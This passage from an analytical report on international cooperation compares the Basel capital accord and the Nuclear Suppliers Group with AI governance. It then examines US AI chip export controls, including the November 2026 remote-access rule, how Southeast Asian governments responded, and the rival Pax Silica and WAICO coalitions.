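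Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, deny that a shared gain explains the agreement. They argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters without putting American banks at a disadvantage, and so shifted part of the cost onto foreign banks, mainly Japanese ones. Japan would have preferred to keep the old arrangement, but American market power made that impossible.

Simmons also emphasises power, but thinks most countries needed little pressure. The United States and Britain dominated world finance, so customers and other banks judged every bank by their standard. A bank that fell short looked weak, which gave its regulator a reason to copy the standard. Simmons contrasts this with money laundering, where a country could attract business by refusing to copy American rules. In that case, the United States and its partners created the Financial Action Task Force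 to review national laws and embarrass countries that did too little.

These explanations make different predictions, and none fits all the evidence. The United States put the 1986 proposal on hold and waited for an agreement that would protect its banks. This supports Oatley and Nabors, but conflicts with Simmons's assumption that the United States was dominant enough to choose its own rules whatever others did. Britain was closer to what Simmons describes. In 1986 the Bank of England promised in *Supervision and competitive conditions* to keep British banks adequately capitalised even without a comprehensive agreement.

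The later spread of the accord fits Simmons's account better. In a survey of 129 countries in the mid-1990s, 92 per cent used a risk-weighted method like Basel's. Most of them had few banks that depended on access to New York or London, so the threat of losing that access cannot explain much of the spread.

Japan is a difficult case for both explanations. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura 2005) found that Japan's finance ministry used the international rules to strengthen its position at home, so the Americans and British were not simply forcing Japan to accept a loss. The compromise on hidden reserves also reduced the cost to Japanese banks. But Japan then applied the rules weakly throughout the 1990s, even though its banks were under market pressure to meet them, which shows that a country can adopt a standard for the sake of its reputation and still not enforce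 it.

It is also uncertain how much of a public good the accord provided. Oatley points out that a loan to a top-rated company required as much capital as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up, which encouraged banks to make the riskier loan at a higher interest rate. Banks could also move their best assets off the balance sheet and keep the worse ones. These flaws are weaker evidence about motives, since regulators may have wanted a safer system and designed the rules badly.

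Each explanation probably accounts for a different stage. Domestic politics explains why the United States wanted an international agreement, access to the New York and London markets explains why the other large financial powers took it seriously, and reputation explains why so many other countries copied it. Fear of contagion gave all of them a reason to want some standard, but it does not explain why they chose this one.

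The accord's successors still depend on the United States. In 2013 the country adopted the first part of Basel III, the standard that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In July 2025 *Basel endgame*, by Kress and co-authors, still discussed whether it should implement the rest. By the end of that year, officials who favoured looser requirements were gaining influence at the Federal Reserve, according to The Asset's *Basel consensus reforms under pressure by US banks*.

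### How the nuclear suppliers organised

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for India's nuclear programme. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty required safeguards on exports of nuclear materials and equipment but did not specifically cover technology. Safeguards are inspections and accounts that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether a country is diverting material to weapons.

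A committee of exporters had already listed goods that required safeguards. But it based its work on the NPT, which France, a major exporter, refused to sign. Other exporters feared that France would take their customers by selling without safeguards.

The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Kissinger, the secretary of state, then chose a small, quiet meeting of the leading exporters over a large public conference. He wanted other countries to share the responsibility because the spread of nuclear weapons would threaten many of them before it threatened the United States. By December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, which made France's participation decisive. West Germany's condition resembles the one in the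 small groups discussed earlier, where each member contributes only if the others do.

The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it could have become one and undercut the other suppliers. It cooperated because it also wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted both superpowers' alliances, so the two worked together to coerce states that would not give up the weapons voluntarily. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, whose view appears in an H-Diplo/ISSF review, gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany. On either account, both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep other countries from getting them.

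France did not want to look like a member of a cartel, so its foreign minister asked that the group decide by consensus, that its decisions not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings be confidential. Kissinger agreed in writing, and the seven governments, including Japan, met in London in April 1975. This supports the prediction that weaker states will join once the leader accepts limits on itself. Deciding by consensus also weakened the rules, since every member could veto anything stricter than it wanted.

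Two sales made the talks urgent. France was arranging to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. West Germany was negotiating a large deal with Brazil that included reactors, reprocessing, and technology for enriching uranium, the other route to bomb material. Because the group's decisions did not apply to existing contracts, the United States had to raise both sales directly with France and West Germany. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the plant. West Germany kept its deal and was uncomfortable with an American proposal for a moratorium on such exports.

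By the end of 1975 the suppliers had agreed on guidelines. A buyer had to promise not to make nuclear explosives with what it bought, protect the material physically and accept IAEA safeguards on items from a common list. Suppliers also promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They could not agree on whether a buyer had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors or only those that used imported items. Canada, Britain and the United States preferred the first condition, known as full-scope safeguards, but France refused because it would have imposed NPT duties on countries outside the treaty. Kissinger did not press the point for fear of losing France.

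The group grew to fifteen governments and in 1978 published its guidelines through the IAEA, partly to dispel suspicions that it was a secret cartel. By then it had stopped holding full meetings, a pause that lasted more than thirteen years. France saw little reason to continue, and the new Carter administration had moved its main concern, reprocessing, to a separate international study.

Pakistan, which was now pursuing enrichment, exploited the group's unfinished work by buying ordinary industrial parts that were not on its list. These included inverters, electrical devices used in factories that can also run the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Britain had signs of this as early as 1976. Because the group was not meeting, Britain asked other manufacturing countries one by one to stop such sales. The group met again only in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. In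 1992 it agreed on controls for industrial items with nuclear uses and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. France joined the NPT the same year. Stewart concludes that the regime became functional only then, eighteen years after India's test.

### The exception for India

The 1992 rule stopped most nuclear trade with India, which kept its weapons facilities closed to inspectors. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to resume this trade. To do so, the United States had to persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception, which any of the group's 45 members at the time could block.

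Many members objected to the exception. The peace organisation WILPF reported that almost half of them proposed about 50 amendments in August 2008, and that the United States accepted some. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* recounts that six governments led calls to end the trade if India tested another weapon and to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. China also seems to have worked against the exception in private. Lewis (2008), an arms control specialist, wrote that Bush apparently had to appeal directly to China's president, Hu Jintao.

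The group approved the exception on 6 September, allowing its members to supply India's civilian facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) bases the exception on India's voluntary commitments, including a moratorium on nuclear tests, but does not say that trade will stop if India breaks them. Any member can call for consultations, but because the group decides by consensus, a single member could prevent it from ending the trade.

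The guidelines had no legal force, but they constrained the United States, which spent three years seeking an exception instead of ignoring them and accepted changes to its draft. But it still got most of what it wanted, and one diplomat told Reuters that many members had felt pressured by the Americans. A veto protected France in 1975, when the United States badly needed French cooperation. It gave small states less protection in 2008, when the United States cared more about the outcome than they did and could make refusal damaging to them.

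### What made common rules possible

Four conditions helped in these cases. AI chips meet more of them than AI models do.

| Condition | Bank capital | Nuclear exports | AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a bottleneck | New York and London | Reactors and fuel technology | Yes, for now | No, once developers publish the weights |
| Few suppliers | Two centres, then twelve countries | Seven governments | Yes | Few at the frontier, but in rival states |
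| Benefits for those who comply | Market access and a good reputation | Reactors and fuel | Possible | Weak |
| A rival that shares the fear | Not needed | The Soviet Union | No, for controls aimed at China | Possibly, for misuse and accidents |

Advanced chips are a bottleneck because so few companies can make them, and those who control the supply can refuse to sell them. The United States does not control all of these companies, so its partners could make demands, as France did in 1975. Pakistan's enrichment programme shows how a determined buyer can get around a bottleneck by assembling its own equipment from parts that exporters had trouble telling apart from harmless goods. Telling them apart is even harder with AI chips, because the same chip can be used for harmless or dangerous purposes.

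Having few suppliers makes it easier to reach an agreement and to notice when someone breaks it. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a small number of governments could in principle set conditions for all of them. But those governments include the United States and China, which are not allies, whereas the United States and Japan were allies when they negotiated over bank capital. Copying a model's weights also creates new suppliers, which was not a problem with reactors.

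Compliance also has to bring a benefit. Countries that accepted safeguards could buy reactors and fuel, and access to chips could serve the same purpose in AI. The reputational benefit that helped spread the Basel Accord would be harder to reproduce for AI models. A bank can publish its capital ratio, and customers can compare it with the 8 per cent minimum. There is no equally simple and accepted measure of how safe a model is, so a country with strict rules would find it hard to prove that its models deserve more trust.

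The largest difference between the nuclear guidelines and American chip controls is the rival's position. The Soviet Union helped write the nuclear guidelines and lost little by following them, because it already had nuclear weapons and the rules restricted other countries. The chip controls mainly target China, which therefore has a strong incentive to evade them and develop its own suppliers. They more closely resemble CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to Communist countries during the Cold War. French officials told the British in the 1970s that they did not want a nuclear version of CoCom. In an AI agreement closer to the nuclear one, the United States and China would jointly keep dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons, from terrorists and other third parties. Both countries could want this while competing over everything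 else, but they would also have to stop their own developers from publishing models with those capabilities.

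## United States controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. No treaty supports these export controls, but they can block sales between foreign companies outside the United States. They are therefore the best available test of what a state can do by controlling a bottleneck in the supply chain.

### Licences and foreign factories

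The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which products need an export licence and for which destinations. It either judges each application on its merits or refuses by default unless the exporter shows a good reason to approve. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American goods and technology.

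An ordinary export law would not cover most of Nvidia's chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule covers them by extending US law to products made abroad if the factory used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Practically every advanced chip factory uses these, so TSMC needs American permission to ship an advanced chip to China even if the chip never enters the United States. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule now covers advanced chips whatever their destination.

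The controls also depend on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, a company has needed a licence wherever it takes delivery if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or one of about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that their foreign subsidiaries were still covered, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

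### How BIS measures a chip

BIS needs a number that separates an AI processor from the chip in a games console. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

A chip can usually perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying operations per second by the bit length gives roughly the same result for both. The October 2023 rules set the main threshold at 4,800.

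| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.5 |

A second test stops manufacturers from avoiding the threshold by selling many small chips instead of one large one. It uses performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the most restricted category if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100 has a density of about 19. A less restricted category starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a density of about 3 and fell just below both the 2,400 TPP limit and the 3.2 density limit.

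Total processing performance (TPP) does not account for memory, a serious omission because running a trained model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it was valuable for serving users even though it was weak for training. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 based on how fast the chip moves data.

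### Closing one gap after another

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but had slower connections to other chips. A year later, BIS brought both chips under control by dropping the connection test, and it added the density test.

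The United States also wanted to stop China from making its own advanced chips, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan also sold the necessary machines and could have taken American companies' customers. The United States restricted its own companies first, then persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for some advanced lithography machines that September. Each government acted under its own law, without a treaty. In September 2024, BIS created a category for items on which partner countries have matching controls (Expeditors, *BIS Adds New Controls on Advanced Technologies*, 2024).

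The Wassenaar Arrangement, formed in 1996 to succeed CoCom, was already an international forum for such controls. Its 42 member states agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian technology. But it decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, could block new chip controls. It had strong reason to do so after invading Ukraine in 2022, when it was itself a target of Western chip controls. Even without Russia, the arrangement would have been weak, because its members decide for themselves whether to approve a sale. The United States chose a three-country forum because no member would use a veto. Drezner describes great powers doing the same when other states object to the rules they want.

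### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to replace these separate measures with a single global system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out this system, which sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
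| First | The United States and 18 close partners | Few limits |
| Second | Most of the world | National caps, with more for approved companies |
| Third | China, Russia and others under arms embargoes | Almost none |

Each country in the second tier was capped at 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by agreeing to align its export controls and security standards with American ones, and a company could exceed the cap by meeting security requirements. The rule also introduced the first controls on model weights, which covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is the closest the United States has come to offering other countries compute in exchange for commitments. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the aim as giving access to American chips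 and models to countries and companies that accept certain safety and security measures.

Many recipients of the offer disliked it. Nvidia opposed the rule, and the second tier included Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, which had not expected the United States to limit their access to chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. It promised a replacement, which took another eighteen months.

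US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times between April 2025 and January 2026. The United States began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant them. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, for a 25 per cent share. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, including the H200. Under conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer had to screen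 its own customers for prohibited users.

In January 2025 the United States planned to ration chips to Portugal, and in January 2026 it was willing to consider selling China a chip whose performance was more than three times the threshold for export controls. An official could defend either one, but the two decisions gave other governments little idea of what the United States wanted from them.

### The rule of November 2026

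Under all these rules, Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, because data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese customers.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against this practice, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two main controls. One requires an exporter to obtain a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies from China or the other embargoed countries access to a significant amount of computing power, defined as more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that already serve such customers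 have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media.

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100 chips, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. This is low, since the largest training clusters already had more than 100,000 such chips in 2025. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need over ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore applies to companies that run models or train small ones as well as those building frontier models.

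The other control requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The department can add countries to this list. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the licence, but BIS must still receive monthly reports on the chips' specifications and final destination, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). The security reason for the exemption is that BIS can enforce rules more easily against an American company. But the exemption also makes it easier for an American cloud provider to equip a data centre in Malaysia than for a Malaysian one. As with the Basel Accord, the leading state has written a rule that shifts part of the burden onto its companies' foreign competitors.

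Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system.

### How the five countries responded

Malaysia had the most to lose and was the first to agree to comply. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Within two days, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators that they should comply, though Malaysia was still asking the Americans what the rule required (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). A week later, its second finance minister said "We will comply" in an interview (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that a six-month disruption, along with delays to a quarter of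 construction, would cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

Malaysia was also writing the American rule into its own law, in effect letting the United States decide which chips a planned disclosure requirement will cover. It had already added requirements in July 2026 for the export and transit of American AI chips. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, the government now plans to make data centres disclose the AI chips they hold, but only those that US export controls cover.

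Singapore was more guarded, with its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, saying it would seek "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. Singapore has itself been investigating possible chip diversion, and its home affairs ministry complained that American law enforcement agencies had done little to help despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*.

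Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, reminded the Americans that Indonesia was a friend but also non-aligned, and said its use of the chips broke no international law, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). Ten days later, her ministry asked data centres to find out who their customers were and how they used the computing power. *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) reports that the ministry also planned a common position across government and talks with the United States. Thailand's prime minister had said shortly before the announcement that American policy was unlikely to affect the country. Afterwards, the vice-minister for commerce promised to act against companies that re-exported chips and said Thailand would have to talk to the Americans "to make sure that the chips are coming",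 according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

Only Brazil spoke of challenging the rule. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported that the government had not ruled out contesting it, but had made no decision and was not especially worried. Brazilian officials recognised that controlling the supply of chips gave the United States great influence over the market.

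The rule also disrupted business in the region. In late November Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Cloud providers did not know how to apply for the licence even though the 90 days had begun. Some banks stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

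This resembles the earlier example of a leader that raises its charge after others have paid to adapt. Investors built data centres on the understanding that renting out computing time was legal, and the United States changed the terms after they were built. BIS denies this, maintaining that the 2023 controls already prohibited renting computing time to Chinese companies. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing power as a service was not subject to the export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A court may eventually have to decide whether BIS already had that authority.

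### China's answers

China has responded by building its own chips, discouraging purchases of American ones and restricting exports of minerals.

In 2024 China launched its third national semiconductor fund, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Huawei is the main designer of Chinese AI processors. Each of its chips is weaker than Nvidia's best, so the company links 384 of them into one system, which uses more electricity. Production has limited Huawei more than chip performance has. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

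Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States allowed its sale to China again. In September 2025 they told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. These instructions gave Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers but put Chinese AI developers, who generally preferred Nvidia's chips, at some disadvantage.

China also controls a bottleneck, since it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. It began requiring licences for exports of two other metals, gallium and germanium, in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after the Americans tightened their chip controls. In October 2025 it claimed authority over some foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United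 States does over foreign products made with American technology under its foreign direct product rule.

That threat worked, at least for a time. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, at the end of October, China suspended the new rules for a year. The United States suspended, until 9 November 2026, a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by those on it (Federal Register, 2025). A state that controls one bottleneck can therefore be less free to use it if its rival controls another. China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the November 2026 rule and hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

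### How well the controls have worked

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) provides the best public estimate of American and Chinese compute. In its data, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had 15 per cent. The data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese owners had good reason to hide their systems. The figures also count machines by location, so a data centre in Malaysia that serves Chinese customers does not count towards China's share. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast in October 2026 that about three-quarters of China's overseas AI computing would be in Southeast Asia by the end of the year.

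Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. In a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That central estimate is 70 per cent of the most chips that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025, and many of the smuggled chips were more powerful than Huawei's. But 140,000 chips would not have been enough for China to match American companies, some of which each had several times as many.

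Supporters argue that the controls have bought time. The Financial Times report says that four years after the first restrictions, China's leading AI laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia chips, especially for the early stages of training. They had to rent much of this computing power abroad or get it from weaker chips, which is slower and less secure than owning the best ones. BIS also argues that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

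Critics respond that the shortage is temporary but has given China a lasting reason to replace American suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that selling to Chinese companies would keep them dependent on American technology. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. The controls also reduce goodwill toward the United States. *Chip diplomacy* (2026), an editorial in The Jakarta Post, warned that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in a contest over which it had little control.

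The argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American suppliers is weaker than it looks. China evidently did not intend to remain dependent, since it made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, years before the controls, and discouraged purchases of the H20 when the United States was willing to sell it. The controls have probably sped up a policy that China would have pursued anyway, while making it harder to carry out, because they cover chipmaking machines as well as chips. How much this matters depends on whether Chinese factories catch up before the leaders in AI gain a lasting advantage, and nobody can estimate either date with much confidence.

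### The power to deny and the power to set rules

The November rule has shown that chip controls can change other governments' policies as well as stop sales. Within two weeks, Malaysia was shaping a disclosure law around the rule, and Indonesia was asking data centres to check what their customers did with computing power. A safety regime would need the same kind of information about who has large numbers of chips and how they use them. None of the five governments helped write the rule, but all except Brazil quickly promised to comply or negotiate.

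But the American rule does not require any of them to take safety measures such as testing models, reporting accidents or protecting weights from theft. It also removed the parts of the Diffusion Rule that came closest to requiring such measures. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on model weights and the authorisation scheme for approved data centres among the deleted provisions.

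A future administration could restore them and offer chips in return for safety compliance, but it would still have trouble influencing the developers who matter most. American companies train most of the leading models and need no export licence to use chips at home. Chinese companies train most of the others, and the United States restricts their supply because they are Chinese, whatever safety precautions they take, so they have no reason to comply. Chip controls can therefore put pressure on Malaysia, which trains no frontier models, much more easily than on the two countries that do. To influence Chinese developers, the United States would have to be willing to sell to them if they met its safety conditions. The January 2026 policy on the H200 set conditions for sales, but they concerned volumes, payment and unauthorised users rather than safety.

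The reversals make any such offer less credible. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States announced a worldwide system of controls and dropped it, restricted the H20 and then lifted the restriction, moved to allow H200 sales, and imposed licence requirements on five more countries. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so a buyer has to guess how the rules will change several times over. Disagreement inside the American government is part of the cause. BIS announced the November rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb China's access* (2026) reported that the treasury secretary had accused the commerce secretary of resisting tougher controls. In Kindleberger's terms, the United States has the means to lead on compute but has not decided whether to sell chips widely, deny them to China or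 trade them for common rules.

The United States has so far lost few customers by changing its terms, because buyers have hardly any other suppliers. Theory predicts that smaller states will avoid depending on a leader that can change its terms at will, but they can do so only if they have a real alternative, and Huawei has struggled to supply even China. If Chinese companies begin to export competitive chips in large numbers, Malaysia and its neighbours will be able to compare the two suppliers' terms, including how often each has changed them.

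## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States can license AI chips on its own authority, but it relies on other countries to supply minerals, build chipmaking machines and manufacture the chips. In December 2025 it began organising these countries through Pax Silica, a joint declaration on the supply chains behind AI. Seven months later China and 28 other states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. The United States and China each describe their own project as cooperative, but in August 2026 Reuters reported that American officials had drafted a letter telling partner countries they could not belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO.

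### What the Pax Silica signatories promised

The Pax Silica Declaration is about 500 words long and creates no binding duties. Its signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek", but they promise nothing specific enough for another government to enforce. The declaration provides for no secretariat, budget or voting procedure and has no rule for admitting or expelling members. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes the full text in its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

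The signatories want to cooperate along the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models, and to reduce their "excessive dependencies". They intend to make foreign investment more secure and to act against overcapacity and dumping. Western governments often accuse Chinese industry of both, although the text does not name China. The signatories also see a need to cooperate in enforcing their policies on sensitive technology, which could include export controls.

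In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is much vaguer than the offer in the abandoned Diffusion Rule, which specified how many extra chips a government could get by aligning its export controls with American ones.

The first seven signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, so the totals may differ only over Taiwan. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the Netherlands, home of ASML, as a member. The group therefore includes almost every bottleneck in advanced chipmaking: American design, Dutch and Japanese machines, South Korean memory and, on Bean's count, Taiwanese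 factories.

India and the European Union joined later, for different reasons. India was absent in December 2025, and some worried that it had missed the chance to shape the initiative. It signed in February 2026, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting, sooner than Bhandari (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, had expected. The EU signed on 25 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites secure supply chains, better coordination with partners and new business for European companies. The Declaration has no clause on how governments should regulate AI, so the EU could sign it without changing its own AI law.

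The main criticisms of Pax Silica, according to Bean, are that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it well placed to coordinate supply chains. The lack of binding duties probably helped it grow, because governments could sign without asking their parliaments to change any law. For the same reason, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much cooperation there is.

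### The AI Opportunity Statement

In late June 2026 the State Department held a second Pax Silica summit in Washington, where 35 governments signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. It covers regulation, which the Declaration did not address. Its signatories commit to favouring growth over strict rules on AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Ten more countries joined Pax Silica itself that week.

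American officials had already explained what they wanted from such a text. After India signed the Declaration, New India Abroad reported, one official said the United States believed in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and would resist censorship and burdensome regulation that applied beyond a country's borders. This is a position on regulation, even though it opposes most rules. A government that wanted mandatory safety tests for frontier models could still argue that they would help growth by building public trust, but its argument would go against the general aim of a text it had signed.

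The Statement has more signatories than the Declaration, so at least nine of its 35 signatories had not joined Pax Silica. Signing let them show support for American policy without joining a group that might expect them to act on investment or exports.

### What members can expect to receive

American programmes, not either text, provide the concrete benefits. The largest programme is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign customers. Each package combines chips and data centre equipment with data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Companies whose packages the government selects can seek federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but must still comply with export controls.

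Selling complete packages is partly strategic. A customer who buys only American chips can run a Chinese model on them, but one who buys the whole package starts with an American model and has to pay to switch. The emphasis on American packages could cause friction within the coalition, because members such as Japan and South Korea have large technology companies of their own and want to sell as well as buy.

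Poorer members can get assistance. In July 2026 the State Department was inviting proposals for an aid project that would begin in Panama and then extend to other signatories (US State Department, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, 2026). Some members also have separate arrangements with Washington, such as an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026).

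Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee access to chips. The State Department offers access through Pax Silica, but the Commerce Department decides who gets it. Singapore was one of the first seven signatories, yet the American licence requirement of November 2026 still applied to it.

### How China founded WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at China's main AI conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Russian President Vladimir Putin expressed support for it in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026. By June, China was stepping up preparations and inviting all countries to take part, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

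Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's proposal. 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* names them all:

| Region | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
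| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |

None of the countries on the list belongs to the G7 or the European Union, but Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia and Malaysia all have substantial ties with the United States. India is absent, although it belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. Developing countries have therefore not collectively moved towards China.

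More states signed at the end of July, including Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China counted 38 founding members.

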